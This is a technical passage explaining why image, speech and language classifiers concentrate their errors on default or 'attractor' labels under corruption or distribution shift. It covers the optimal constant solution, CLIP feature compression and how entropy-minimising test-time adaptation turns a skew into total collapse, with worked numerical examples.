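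In the noise test, the pictures were grey and low in contrast. Geirhos and colleagues added a random number between −w and w to each pixel's value, which ranged from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at w = 0.1 | Most common answer at w = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | no strong favourite |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | "dog", 62.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | "bottle", 85.7% |
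| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | "bottle", 92.3% |

At noise levels of w = 0.6 and above, AlexNet and GoogLeNet labelled almost every image "bottle", so the entropy of their responses was close to zero out of a possible four bits. At w = 0.6, people were right only 16.8% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing, but their answers still covered the 16 categories fairly evenly.

Low accuracy alone therefore doesn't make errors concentrate on a few labels. Geirhos and colleagues also compared people and networks at noise levels where their accuracy was about the same. The networks fell to 16.8% accuracy at noise levels between w = 0.10 and w = 0.19, much lower than people needed, and their errors already followed a clearly different pattern from people's.

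The 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues extended the comparison to twelve kinds of degradation. ResNet-152, which labelled almost every noisy picture "bottle", predicted "dog" or "bird" disproportionately often under phase noise. Phase noise randomly shifts each of the wave patterns that make up a picture, which scrambles shapes but keeps the mix of coarse and fine detail. The labels a network overpredicts therefore depend on the corruption as well as the network. In both studies, category frequencies in the training data did not fully explain which labels were overpredicted.

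These networks date from 2012 to 2016, but newer tests show similar skews. In 2026 work by Nielen and colleagues, for example, classifiers labelled many foggy photographs "geyser".

When Geirhos and colleagues trained networks from scratch on a given distortion, the skew disappeared, and the entropy of their answers stayed close to four bits even at strengths where accuracy was low. A network can therefore lose most of the information in a picture and still spread its answers across the labels. The answers concentrate on a few labels when the type of degradation was absent from the network's training data.

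### The best answer for a network that ignores its input

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose that networks do fall back on a sensible guess. They define the optimal constant solution as the single output that minimises the average training loss for a network that ignores its input:

f* = argmin over f of (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the correct answer for training example i and L is the loss. For a network that predicts people's ages with squared error as its loss, f* is the average age in the training data. The hypothesis is that a network's output moves towards f* as inputs become less like the training data.

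Most classifiers train with the cross-entropy loss, which for each example is −log of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Suppose the network gives every input the same probabilities pₖ, and label k makes up a share qₖ of the training examples. The average loss is then

−Σₖ qₖ log pₖ = −Σₖ qₖ log qₖ + Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ / pₖ).

The first term on the right is the entropy of the label frequencies, which the network cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p is from q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when pₖ = qₖ for every label. The best constant output is therefore the list of training label frequencies.

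Differentiating with respect to the logits gives the same result. The slope of this average loss with respect to the logit of label k is pₖ − qₖ, so gradient descent raises the logit when the label's probability pₖ is below its frequency qₖ and lowers it when pₖ is above qₖ.

An over-represented catch-all class can become the fallback answer in this way. Suppose 40% of the recordings in a speech training set are labeled "unknown" and eleven commands share the rest equally, at about 5.5% each. The optimal constant solution uses these proportions as its probabilities. A network that reverts to it completely will label every recording "unknown", even though its probabilities imply that this is wrong 60% of the time. It does so without being taught that unclear speech belongs in the catch-all class. Object detectors are a more extreme case because their training data contains far more background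 than objects.

Developers can change the constant prediction by weighting the loss. If each example of label k counts wₖ times, the best constant prediction is proportional to wₖqₖ, so weights of 1/qₖ give every label the same probability. Geirhos and colleagues used weights of this kind when they trained networks on degraded pictures.

### How the signal fades inside the network

A typical layer computes σ(Wφ(x) + b). Here φ(x) is the set of features that the layer receives, W is a matrix of weights, b is a set of bias terms, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Only Wφ(x) depends on the input. Kang and colleagues followed both parts through networks that classified increasingly rotated digits or increasingly noisy photographs, and found a sequence of effects:

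1. During training, W becomes sensitive mainly to a limited set of directions, the ones that the features of training inputs occupy.
2. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside these directions, so multiplying them by W gives smaller values.
3. The loss accumulates over the layers. Close to the output, the bias terms, which are the same for every input, increasingly decide the result.
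4. The bias terms on their own produce roughly the optimal constant solution. Kang and colleagues checked this by setting the features in a late layer to zero and computing the output.

A fallback label can win even when the features still favour the correct label. Suppose the features of a clean recording favour "stop" over "unknown" by 6 points, and the bias terms favour "unknown" by 1, so "stop" wins by 5. If corruption shrinks the features to a tenth of their size, they favour "stop" by only 0.6 points, and "unknown" wins by 0.4.

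Kang and colleagues used eight datasets to test whether networks revert to the optimal constant solution on unfamiliar inputs. These inputs included corrupted photographs, sketches, skin images from other countries and product reviews by other customers. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the networks' outputs came to the optimal constant solution. The trend held for convolutional networks and a small language model, and for three loss functions.

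One of these losses trains the network to predict a number and a margin of uncertainty. The predicted uncertainty grew as the inputs became less familiar. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink towards zero.

Kang and colleagues measured the average distance between outputs and the constant, which doesn't show how many inputs received the same label. To strengthen the shift in the product reviews, they also kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified. The model's predictions may have been less confident on those reviews than on unfamiliar reviews in general, which would bring its outputs closer to the constant.

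They also prove a theorem about a simplified network with two labels, no bias terms, and ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. The network is deeper and wider than the task requires, fits every training example, and trains by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier mathematical work showed that training under these conditions favours weight matrices that respond strongly to essentially one direction. By the theorem, if the features of unfamiliar inputs have almost no component along that direction in some layer, the final output will be small. The theorem doesn't show whether real unfamiliar inputs meet this condition, but the measurements on digits and photographs suggest that they often do.

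If the same network has one bias term added at the end, and the two labels are written as +1 and −1, the bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. If 30 of 40 such examples have the label +1, the bias favours +1. The bias matches the optimal constant solution only if these examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

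### Does "bottle" fit this account?

The two sets of findings seem to conflict at first. Kang and colleagues report that outputs approach the training frequencies, whereas Geirhos and colleagues saw networks settle on labels that these frequencies do not explain.

The two groups' findings may conflict partly because they measured different things, though this is an inference that neither group tested. ImageNet has a similar number of training images for each of its 1,000 labels, so the optimal constant solution is nearly flat, at about 0.001 per label. If the bias terms give one label 0.0012 and the others about 0.001, the output almost exactly matches the predicted constant. But every input that fully reverts to this output gets that one label, for reasons unrelated to label frequency.

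The 16 categories allow a sharper test of whether a network reverts to a constant, flat output. Geirhos and colleagues scored each category in the 2018 study by adding up the softmax values of all its ImageNet labels. ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds, so a flat output gives "dog" a total of more than 0.1, far more than any category with only a few labels. A network that reverts to such an output should therefore answer "dog". That fits ResNet-152 under phase noise, where "dog" was one of the two most common answers. But it doesn't explain "bottle" under uniform noise, because ImageNet has far fewer kinds of bottle than breeds of dog. To answer "bottle", the network must have given the bottle labels much more than an equal share of the probability.

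The networks' confidence is also hard to reconcile with reversion. A network approaching a flat constant should become less and less certain as pictures get worse. Geirhos and colleagues computed the softmax entropy over all 1,000 labels and found that it generally rose as pictures got worse, but fell again in all three networks at some high levels of uniform noise. It also fell with eidolon distortions, which scramble parts of a picture, and for ResNet-152 with strong blur.

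When the noise is strong, the network is most likely responding to the noise itself. Geirhos and colleagues suggested in 2017 that networks may treat noise as part of an object's surface, while people see it as a layer in front of the object. "Bottle" would then be a response to the texture of the noise, much as a network responds to the features of the dominant class in a universal perturbation.

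Kang and colleagues found exceptions to reversion that fit this explanation. In one network, adversarially perturbed handwritten digits produced outputs further from the constant than clean digits did, and larger representations in every layer measured. Another network estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces. Blurring the photographs shrank its representations and moved its estimates towards the constant. Impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, enlarged the representations and moved the estimates away from the constant, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

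Checking whether representations shrink or grow may therefore help distinguish the two causes. This would not always be enough, because corruption can also make the representations of different images more alike. This effect, called feature compression, also occurs in vision-language models.

Theory doesn't guarantee reversion in general either. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) explains that a ReLU network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. The outermost regions are unbounded, and as an input moves further out in one, the gaps between the logits usually keep growing and the network's confidence approaches 100%. This result is compatible with reversion on corrupted photographs, which don't go that far out because their pixel values stay between black and white.

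*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that for infinitely wide networks without layer normalisation, a step that rescales features to a standard size, there is always some training set that leads to extremely large outputs away from the data. In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, the representations of smaller networks shrank similarly with and without normalisation. Reversion is thus a common tendency under moderate shifts, and it depends on the data and the corruption.

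### Making abstention the fallback

If a network gives a constant output when the input carries little signal, developers can choose a loss for which that constant is a safe action. Kang and colleagues demonstrated this with CIFAR-10, whose ten labels are equally common. The system earns +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Their network predicts the reward for each of the eleven actions (ten labels plus abstaining), and the system takes the one with the highest predicted reward.

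With squared error as the loss, the optimal constant solution is the average reward of each action over the training data. Any particular label is right for one photograph in ten, so its average reward is

(1/10) × 1 + (9/10) × (−4) = 0.1 − 3.6 = −3.5.

The average reward for abstaining is 0. A network that has lost the signal therefore predicts a reward of about −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so the system abstains. On a clear photograph, a label with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p − 4(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is more than 0.8.

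An ordinary classifier behaves differently even if "abstain" is one of its labels. Naming the correct class is always the best action in its training data, so "abstain" never appears there as a label and the constant prediction gives it no probability. On four image datasets, the classifier almost never abstained, while the reward-predicting system abstained more often as the images became less familiar. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward-predicting system's advantage grew as the images became less familiar.

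The rewards have to make abstaining the best choice when the input carries little signal. If the penalty for a wrong label were only 0.1, the average reward for each of the ten labels would be 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01, slightly better than abstaining. Since all ten would have the same average reward, small differences between the labels would again decide which one the system gives.

This kind of abstention also depends on the signal fading. If the network responds to noise as it would to an object's texture, the predicted reward for that object's label may rise above zero, and the system will give a confident wrong answer.

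### Hard training examples can set the default

The label frequencies in the whole training set may not be the relevant ones. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2 7B, a language model already trained on a large body of text. They sorted multiple-choice questions with the options A to D by how well the model could already answer them, then trained it further on those questions.

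One version of the training set spread the correct answers to all questions evenly over the four letters. Another kept this even spread for familiar questions, but its answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. The models trained on each version both favoured the correct letter on familiar new questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second model's approached 50% B and 50% C.

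The explanation resembles the optimal constant solution, applied to only part of the data. When a model cannot work out the answers to some training questions, it can still lower its loss on them by learning which answers such questions tend to have. It later guesses those same answers for unfamiliar questions.

A second experiment used trivia questions with free-form answers. When the training set gave "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, the model gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" answers were assigned to random questions, unfamiliarity did not affect how often the model gave that answer. The effect must therefore have come from the answer's link to unfamiliar questions rather than its frequency in the training set.

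The same may hold for a catch-all class in an ordinary classifier, though these experiments did not test it. If most of the unclear recordings in a training set are labeled "unknown", the classifier could fall back on that label even if it is no more common than the others.

### Default labels in language models

Developers can also use a language model as a classifier without further training. They write a prompt with a few labelled examples, add the text to classify, and compare the probabilities the model gives to the label words. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) found that GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training text. In a task with topic labels, the frequency of a label's name correlated with how often GPT-3 predicted it (r = 0.67).

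An input without content can reveal such a default. For yes/no questions, *RBCorr* (2026) describes a prompt that contains one question with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", followed by "N/A" in place of a third question. Any difference between the probabilities of "yes" and "no" should then come from the model and the prompt. The usual correction averages each label's probability over a few inputs without content and divides the label's later probabilities by that average. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this assumes an unbiased model would give all labels equal probability on such inputs.

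A truly empty input is hard to find. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) found that correcting with "N/A" made the model GPT-J lean towards "positive" in sentiment tasks, while correcting with the same number of random English words did not. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a problem with tasks that compare two texts. If both are "N/A", they match, and the model leans towards the label for a pair in which one text follows from the other.

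In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Two generate text word by word, and three are diffusion models, which fill in masked words over several rounds. The models classified film reviews or statements about safety, using 20 pairs of label words. Some pairs were unrelated to the task, such as "circle" for a favourable review and "square" for an unfavourable one. With four or more examples in the prompt, "circle" accounted for over 80% of answers in 170 of 172 tests. With "strong" and "weak" as labels, all five models worked properly.

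The default label was often visible before the model had seen any examples. Guo and Yuan found 45 combinations of a model and a label pair in which predictions collapsed onto one label. In 33 of them, the model already leaned towards that label with no examples in the prompt. When they also left out the text to classify, the model leaned towards that label in 28 of the 37 cases they could test. How common the label words are in ordinary text did not predict the default. Among 14 collapsed cases with a large difference in word frequency, predictions collapsed onto the more common word in seven.

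These defaults are only tendencies. One model tended to predict "safe" when the prompt had no examples, but always predicted "unsafe" when it had at least four. In a larger test with four labels, the dominant label was the one the model had initially favoured in 33% of collapsed cases, only a little above the 25% expected by chance.

The texts in these tests were complete and readable, so a default label can win without any corruption of the input. Guo and Yuan looked for the cause in the log-odds of the two labels,

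s(x) = log( P(first label | x) / P(second label | x) ),

where x is the whole prompt. For the 45 collapsed cases with eight examples, they subtracted the average of s over all the test texts. This evened out the answers in every case and restored accuracy in 36. In those 36, the model's log-odds still reflected the content of the text, but a constant shift towards one label was larger than the differences between texts, as in the earlier example where "unknown" beats "stop". In the other nine, the remaining differences contained no useful information. Correcting with empty inputs evened out the answers in only 16 of the 45 cases, so an empty input often reveals which label is the default but underestimates how strong it is.

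Larger models may be less prone to such defaults. In the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), larger models and models trained to follow instructions relied less on whichever label was most common in the prompt. But *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) reports that with a single example in the prompt, Phi-4 gave every item the same label on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another.

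The prompt alone can also create a default. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) tested six models with up to 8 billion parameters on prompts whose examples all had the same label. Accuracy fell to 12% or less. When the examples had various nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", the model put 42% to 67% of its probability on those words and less than 0.2% on a meaningful label such as "dog".

One of the models that Guo and Yuan tested, a diffusion model trained for chat, sometimes answered with a catch-all label that was not one of the two in the prompt. With three to eight examples in the prompt, it answered "neutral" in roughly 9% to 19% of cases. These answers disappeared by 24 examples. The version without chat training never gave an answer outside the two labels.

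## How corruption moves many inputs into one class's region

A network can respond strongly to a corrupted image and still misclassify it. If the corruption pushes the features of many different images in the same direction, they may end up in one class's region, and that class then accounts for many of the wrong predictions. Much of the evidence comes from the image-text model CLIP, whose classification rule is simple enough to analyse.

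### How CLIP chooses a label

CLIP has two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, its image feature, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length, its text feature. To classify photographs, a user writes one text per label, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a truck". CLIP scales all features to length one and computes the cosine similarity f · tₖ between the image feature f and the text feature tₖ of each label k. The similarity is 1 if the two features point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The label with the highest similarity wins, and softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

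pₖ = exp(f · tₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(f · tⱼ / τ)

The temperature τ is about 0.01, so small differences in similarity have large effects. A lead of 0.01 makes one label 2.7 times as probable as another, and a lead of 0.05 makes it almost 150 times as probable.

In the networks that revert to a constant answer, corruption shrinks the features until the bias terms determine the prediction. CLIP's final features always have length one, so corruption can only change their direction. A class's region is the set of directions closer to its text feature than to any other class's.

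### Features become more alike

Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, measured feature compression by averaging the cosine similarity between CLIP's features for pairs of images. On clean CIFAR-10 photographs, the average was 0.79, already high because CLIP's image features all lie in a narrow cone. Strong Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel, raised it to 0.92. All 15 standard corruptions raised the average. Weather effects and most kinds of blur raised it to 0.82–0.85, and the three kinds of noise raised it to 0.90–0.92. The more a corruption compressed the features, the more accuracy CLIP lost (r = 0.91).

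Kang and Guo repeated the measurement on six other image-text models. The average similarity before corruption ranged from 0.43 to 0.85, but every corruption raised it in every model.

A higher average doesn't show whether images of different classes become more alike or only images of the same class. Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, separated the two with a pair of variances:

- The within-class variance is the average squared distance between an image's feature and the mean feature of its class.
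- The between-class variance is the average squared distance between the class means and the mean of all images.

Both variances fell as corruption became more severe. Bao and colleagues then compared them with accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 labels, in 76 settings (15 corruptions at five strengths, plus clean images). Accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the between-class variance and 0.86 with the within-class variance.

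These correlations would be expected if compression causes errors, but they don't prove that it does. Stronger corruption also destroys detail in the picture, which would lower accuracy even if the features stayed spread out. The correlations are also with accuracy, which can fall without errors concentrating on one label.

### Why the features converge

Bao and colleagues explain the compression with a simplified model of two equally common classes. Each image's feature has four parts, which lie at right angles to one another:

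- a class part, which points one way for the first class and the opposite way for the second, with squared length A
- unrelated content such as the background, which varies randomly between images, with squared length B
- a shared corruption part, identical for all images, with squared length s²C
- random corruption noise, different for each image, with squared length s²D

Here s is the strength of the corruption. The squared length of the whole feature is the sum of the four, and scaling the feature to length one divides everything by that sum. For a large number of images, this gives

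between-class variance = A / (A + B + s²C + s²D)

within-class variance = (B + s²D) / (A + B + s²C + s²D).

As s grows, the denominator of the first formula grows while its numerator stays the same, so the between-class variance falls. The within-class variance also falls if the shared part is large enough compared with the random noise.

Suppose A = 2, B = 6, C = 28 and D = 4. Without corruption (s = 0), the between-class variance is 2/8 = 0.25 and the within-class variance is 6/8 = 0.75. With s = 1, the sum is 2 + 6 + 28 + 4 = 40, and the variances drop to 2/40 = 0.05 and (6 + 4)/40 = 0.25. The shared part makes up the remaining 28/40 = 0.70, which is also the average cosine similarity between two images.

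The model omits an important property of CLIP, in which clean images have an average similarity of 0.79, compared with zero in the model. But the model suggests that compression need not erase class information. If D were zero, both variances would shrink by the same factor, so the two classes would remain as distinct relative to their own spread as before. One could still tell them apart by subtracting the shared part.

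CLIP does not subtract it, and its text features stay where they were. The similarity between an image and a label therefore has two terms,

f · tₖ = (shared part) · tₖ + (individual part) · tₖ,

and the first is the same for every image. It acts as a fixed bonus or penalty for each label. As the individual parts shrink, the fixed term decides more and more of the predictions, much as a constant shift towards one label did in the language models that Guo and Yuan tested.

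### How much one label receives

*Uniformity First* (Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami, 2025) measured the skew in a version of CLIP, run without adaptation on ImageNet-C at the highest corruption strength. It recorded the share of images assigned to the most frequently predicted label. ImageNet-C has 1,000 equally frequent labels, so an even share would be 0.1%.

They also measured compression with the uniformity loss, the average of exp(−d²) over pairs of images, where d is the distance between the two images' features. The loss approaches 1 as the features converge. On clean ImageNet photographs it was 0.513, and accuracy was 67.0%. The table gives the results for ten of the 15 corruptions.

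| Corruption | Uniformity loss | Accuracy | Share of the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.855 | 6.0% | 24.45% |
| Impulse noise | 0.853 | 6.1% | 23.96% |
| Shot noise | 0.839 | 7.9% | 18.89% |
| Snow | 0.686 | 27.8% | 7.01% |
| Glass blur | 0.735 | 11.8% | 6.42% |
| Frost | 0.655 | 27.3% | 5.59% |
| Low contrast | 0.744 | 17.9% | 3.88% |
| Fog | 0.665 | 34.4% | 2.86% |
| Defocus blur | 0.682 | 28.2% | 1.16% |
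| Brightness | 0.601 | 54.8% | 0.73% |

Under Gaussian noise, CLIP gave one label to almost a quarter of all images, about 245 times as many as it would get if predictions were spread evenly across labels. Nearly all of these predictions were wrong, since at most 0.1% of the images could belong to that class. These wrong predictions made up about 26% of all errors.

The compression is similar in size to the one Kang and Guo found. If all pairs of images were equally similar, a uniformity loss of 0.513 would correspond to a cosine similarity of 0.67, and a loss of 0.855 to a similarity of 0.92.

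The correlation between the uniformity loss and the top label's share is 0.92 across all 15 corruptions, but it falls to 0.69 when the three kinds of noise are excluded. Frost and defocus blur reduced accuracy to about the same level, and frost compressed the features slightly less, yet the most common label's share was almost five times as large under frost. The share depends on how far the features converge and also on whether they converge well inside one class's region or near the borders of several.

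Adachi and colleagues tested whether better label texts would improve accuracy on corrupted images. Averaging over 80 different texts per label raised the mean accuracy from 23.1% to 24.0%, while naming the corruption, as in "a photo of a dog corrupted by fog", lowered it to 22.7%. Corruption mainly changed how the image features lay relative to one another. It did not move them much further from the text features as a whole. By one measure, the distance between the two sets was 1.29 for clean images and 1.30 under Gaussian noise.

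Ordinary classifiers, which use learned weights instead of text features, show a similar skew. Kang and Guo tested two of them on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where each label is correct for 10% of the images. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, the most often predicted label made up 25% of predictions for a convolutional network and 16% for a vision transformer.

### From similar features to a single label

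Kang and Guo prove that sufficiently strong compression must send every image to the same label. Their Proposition 1 uses the following quantities:

- K is the number of labels and τ the temperature.
- The spread ε is a distance such that every image feature in a batch lies within ε of one shared direction μ, which has length one.
- k* is the label whose text feature is most similar to μ.
- The lead ρ is the difference between the similarity of k* to μ and that of the runner-up.

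If ρ is greater than 2ε, the average probability of k* over the batch is at least

1 − (K − 1) exp(−(ρ − 2ε) / τ).

In the proof, an image's feature lies at most ε from μ and text features have length one, so the image's similarity to any label differs from μ's by at most ε. In the worst case, the similarity to k* falls by ε and the similarity to a rival label rises by ε. The label k* still leads by at least ρ − 2ε, which is positive, so the image receives the label k*.

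Softmax divides this lead by τ, so each other class has at most exp(−(ρ − 2ε)/τ) times the probability of k*. Together, the K − 1 other classes have at most R = (K − 1) exp(−(ρ − 2ε)/τ) times the probability of k*. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the probability of k* is at least 1/(1 + R), which is at least 1 − R. This lower bound holds for every image, so it also holds for the average.

With ten labels, a temperature of 0.01, a spread of 0.01 and a lead of 0.10, the exponent is −(0.10 − 0.02)/0.01 = −8. Then R = 9 × 0.000335 ≈ 0.003, so the average probability of k* is at least 0.997.

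If the lead is only 0.03, the exponent is −1 and R is about 3.3. The formula then gives 1 − 3.3 = −2.3, which is uninformative because a probability cannot be negative. The appendix of *CAMA* keeps the tighter expression 1/(1 + R), which gives 0.23.

The condition ρ > 2ε still holds in this example, so k* ranks first for every image, even with a probability of only 0.23. The predicted labels collapse completely onto k*, although the network is unsure each time. Whether the condition holds therefore matters more than the size of the bound, and the tighter expression does not relax the condition.

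### Do real features meet the condition?

The average similarity that Kang and Guo measured is enough to estimate the spread. For a large set of features of length one, the average cosine similarity between pairs, c, equals the squared length of their mean. The average similarity between a feature and the direction of that mean is therefore √c. Since the squared distance between two features of length one is 2 minus twice their similarity, the typical (root-mean-square) distance from the shared direction is

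√(2 − 2√c).

For c = 0.92, this gives 0.29. The spread ε must be at least this large, because it has to cover the most distant image and no other choice of direction gives a smaller typical distance. The lead would then have to exceed twice this minimum, or about 0.57.

CLIP's leads are almost certainly far smaller. With a temperature of 0.01 and 1,000 labels, a lead of just 0.10 over every other label would keep an image's softmax entropy below 0.5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Adachi and colleagues measured an average entropy of 3.77 nats under Gaussian noise, which is about as uncertain as an even choice among 43 labels. Their model and dataset differ from those of Kang and Guo, but the gap between the two entropies is too large for that to matter much.

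Accuracy tests the condition more directly. If the condition held for all CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, CLIP would give every image the same label and be right 10% of the time. Kang and Guo report 37.9% accuracy without adaptation, so the condition does not hold for all images, even under one of the corruptions that compress the features most.

The worked example involves much more extreme compression. A spread of 0.01 requires an average similarity of at least 0.9999. Even with a lead as large as 0.10, the features would need an average similarity above 0.9975 to meet the condition.

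Proposition 1 is correct, but at the compression found in practice it supports only the direction of the effect, not its size. One reason is that the proof allows for the worst case, in which an image's feature deviates from the shared direction exactly towards a rival label. This CLIP model's features have 512 dimensions, so a deviation of length 0.29 in a random direction would typically change the similarity to a given text by only about 0.29/√512 ≈ 0.013. Real deviations are not random, since they carry what the model has recognised in the picture, but most of their length probably has little to do with any particular pair of labels.

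A lead of a few hundredths can therefore decide the label for many images but not all. Suppose there are only two labels, and "frog" leads "cat" by 0.01 on average. If the lead follows a bell curve across images with a standard deviation of 0.03, 63% of the images are labeled "frog". If compression reduces the standard deviation to 0.01 and the average lead stays the same, 84% are. This simple model fits the partial skews that Adachi and colleagues measured better than the all-or-nothing condition does. Adaptation to the test data can later turn such a skew into total collapse.

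### The receiving label depends on the corruption and the data

If errors go to whichever class lies closest to the direction that a corruption adds, different corruptions should favour different classes. Islam and colleagues found this pattern in their benchmark. For CIFAR-10, they corrupted photographs and labelled each one with the prediction of a network picked at random from four. They call the class whose frequency rises most the attractor class and report its precision, the share of predictions of that class that are correct.

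| Corruption of CIFAR-10 (strength from 1 to 5) | Wrong labels | Attractor class | Rise in its frequency | Its precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (3) | 49.2% | frog | 22 points | 24.1% |
| Low contrast (5) | 47.3% | cat | 19 points | 26.2% |
| Pixelation (5) | 58.2% | truck | 20 points | 27.3% |
| Glass blur (3) | 64.7% | frog | 30 points | 19.9% |

Each class makes up about 10% of the images, but under glass blur about 40% of all images received the label "frog". Only 19.9% of those labels were correct, so about 32% of all images were wrongly labelled "frog", which is about half of all errors. The same calculation gives about half of all errors for Gaussian noise, 45% for low contrast and 37% for pixelation.

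Most of these errors come from the corruption itself, not from photographs that were already hard to classify. When Islam and colleagues kept only photographs that all four networks had classified correctly before corruption, 61.8% of the networks' labels under glass blur were still wrong.

The same corruption can affect datasets quite differently. Changing the brightness hardly affected the frequencies of predicted labels for CIFAR-10. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it strongly concentrated the predictions, and many digits were misclassified as "8". Impulse noise also shifted predictions towards "8", while rotation shifted them towards "2".

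People can see why some of these shifts happen. Islam and colleagues show a handwritten 5 whose gaps gradually fill with impulse noise until both loops close and it looks like an 8. In a photograph of a dog, lower contrast removes the fur and snout, leaving a dark outline that could be a cat. In such cases the corruption adds or preserves features of the class that receives the errors. A similar match between noise and texture may explain why older networks labelled noisy pictures "bottle".

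Islam and colleagues also tested tabular data, including the Adult dataset of census records. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and most people in the dataset do not. Deleting values from the records often shifted predictions towards this majority class. Multiplying numerical values by 10, 100 or 1,000, as a mistake in units might do, could shift predictions the other way.

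The two results on census records may reflect different mechanisms. Deleting values removes information, so the classifier may fall back on the class frequencies in its training data, which would explain the shift towards the majority class. Multiplying values removes no information but moves the record to a different region, perhaps one where large numbers normally indicate a high income. Islam and colleagues did not test these explanations.

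Attractor classes also depend on the classifier. Islam and colleagues caution that a different pool of networks could have different attractor classes. For example, fog led one classifier to label a quarter of ImageNet photographs "geyser", but in the CLIP model that Adachi and colleagues tested, no label received more than 2.86% of the foggy images.

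## How adapting to test data turns a skew into total collapse

The networks discussed so far kept their weights fixed while processing corrupted inputs. Test-time adaptation updates a network on unlabelled test data while it is in use, to recover some of the accuracy lost to corruption. This often works, but if the network already predicts one label far too often, adaptation can lead it to predict that label for every input.

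### What changes during adaptation

The best-known method comes from *Tent* (2020). It needs a trained network that outputs probabilities, but no labels and no training data. Test inputs arrive in batches, and for each batch the method goes through four steps:

1. Run the network and record its predictions.
2. Compute the softmax entropy of each input and average it over the batch.
3. Calculate how a small set of parameters would have to change to lower this average.
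4. Change them by one small step, and use the updated network for the next batch.

The parameters in step 3 belong to the network's normalisation layers. For a feature x, such a layer computes

y = γ · (x − mean) / (standard deviation) + β.

Tent adjusts only the scale γ and the shift β, so the weights of the final layer stay fixed. Adaptation can therefore move the features but not the decision boundaries between labels.

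In the original version, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a source of instability when batches are small, mix several corruptions or contain mostly one class. Networks that normalise each input separately avoid this problem but can still collapse.

This procedure, called entropy minimisation, relies on the observation that confident predictions are more often right. But entropy is zero whenever all the probability is on one label, whether or not that label is correct. A network that puts all its probability on "geyser" for every photograph therefore scores as well as one that always puts it on the correct label. The *Tent* paper noted that progress on a substitute task can harm the real one, so some other methods have to limit their updates, but it considered this unnecessary for entropy. *ZeroSiam*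 (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) points out two shortcuts that lower entropy without improving the predictions: making all logits larger, and pushing all inputs towards one dominant label.

Kang and Guo derive how a step that lowers the entropy of one input affects its logits. The push on the logit of label k is

pₖ (log pₖ + H),

where H is the input's entropy. In the earlier example of a noisy recording, the softmax values were 0.40 for "unknown", 0.33 for "yes" and 0.27 for "no". The pushes are then about +0.070, −0.009 and −0.061. The leading label always gets the largest push, whether or not it is correct.

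### Four cases, two collapses

Nielen and colleagues compared the predicted labels before and after entropy minimisation, using test images excluded from adaptation. One ResNet-50 was trained to distinguish normal tissue from tumours in images from one hospital, then adapted to images from another. A second ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet and adapted to corrupted photographs.

| Test images | Most common label after adaptation | True share | Predicted share before | Predicted share after |
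|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue from hospital 4 | "normal" | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Tissue from hospital 5 | "normal" | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Photographs with moderate noise | "Christmas stocking" | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Photographs with heavy fog | "geyser" | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

At hospital 5, the network was failing before it adapted. Since only 49.6% of the images were normal, it must have labelled at least 70% of the tumour images "normal". After adapting, it missed every tumour. At hospital 4, the same adaptation method removed most of the skew.

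In these four cases, adaptation led to collapse only where the initial skew was large. Four cases are too few to show how large a skew leads to collapse, but collapse also occurred in others. In a substantial fraction of the 20 possible pairs of training and test hospitals, entropy minimisation reduced accuracy to about 50%, the level of guessing.

Niu and colleagues provide separate evidence that the skew present before adaptation affects whether the network collapses. They averaged the features of a whole batch and had the network classify the average. If the network treated all classes alike, its probabilities for this average should be nearly even. Before adaptation, they were more uneven under strong Gaussian noise than under moderate noise. The imbalance then grew quickly under strong noise, and the network collapsed. Under moderate noise, the imbalance stayed stable and adaptation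 worked.

### Merging clusters and a fixed boundary

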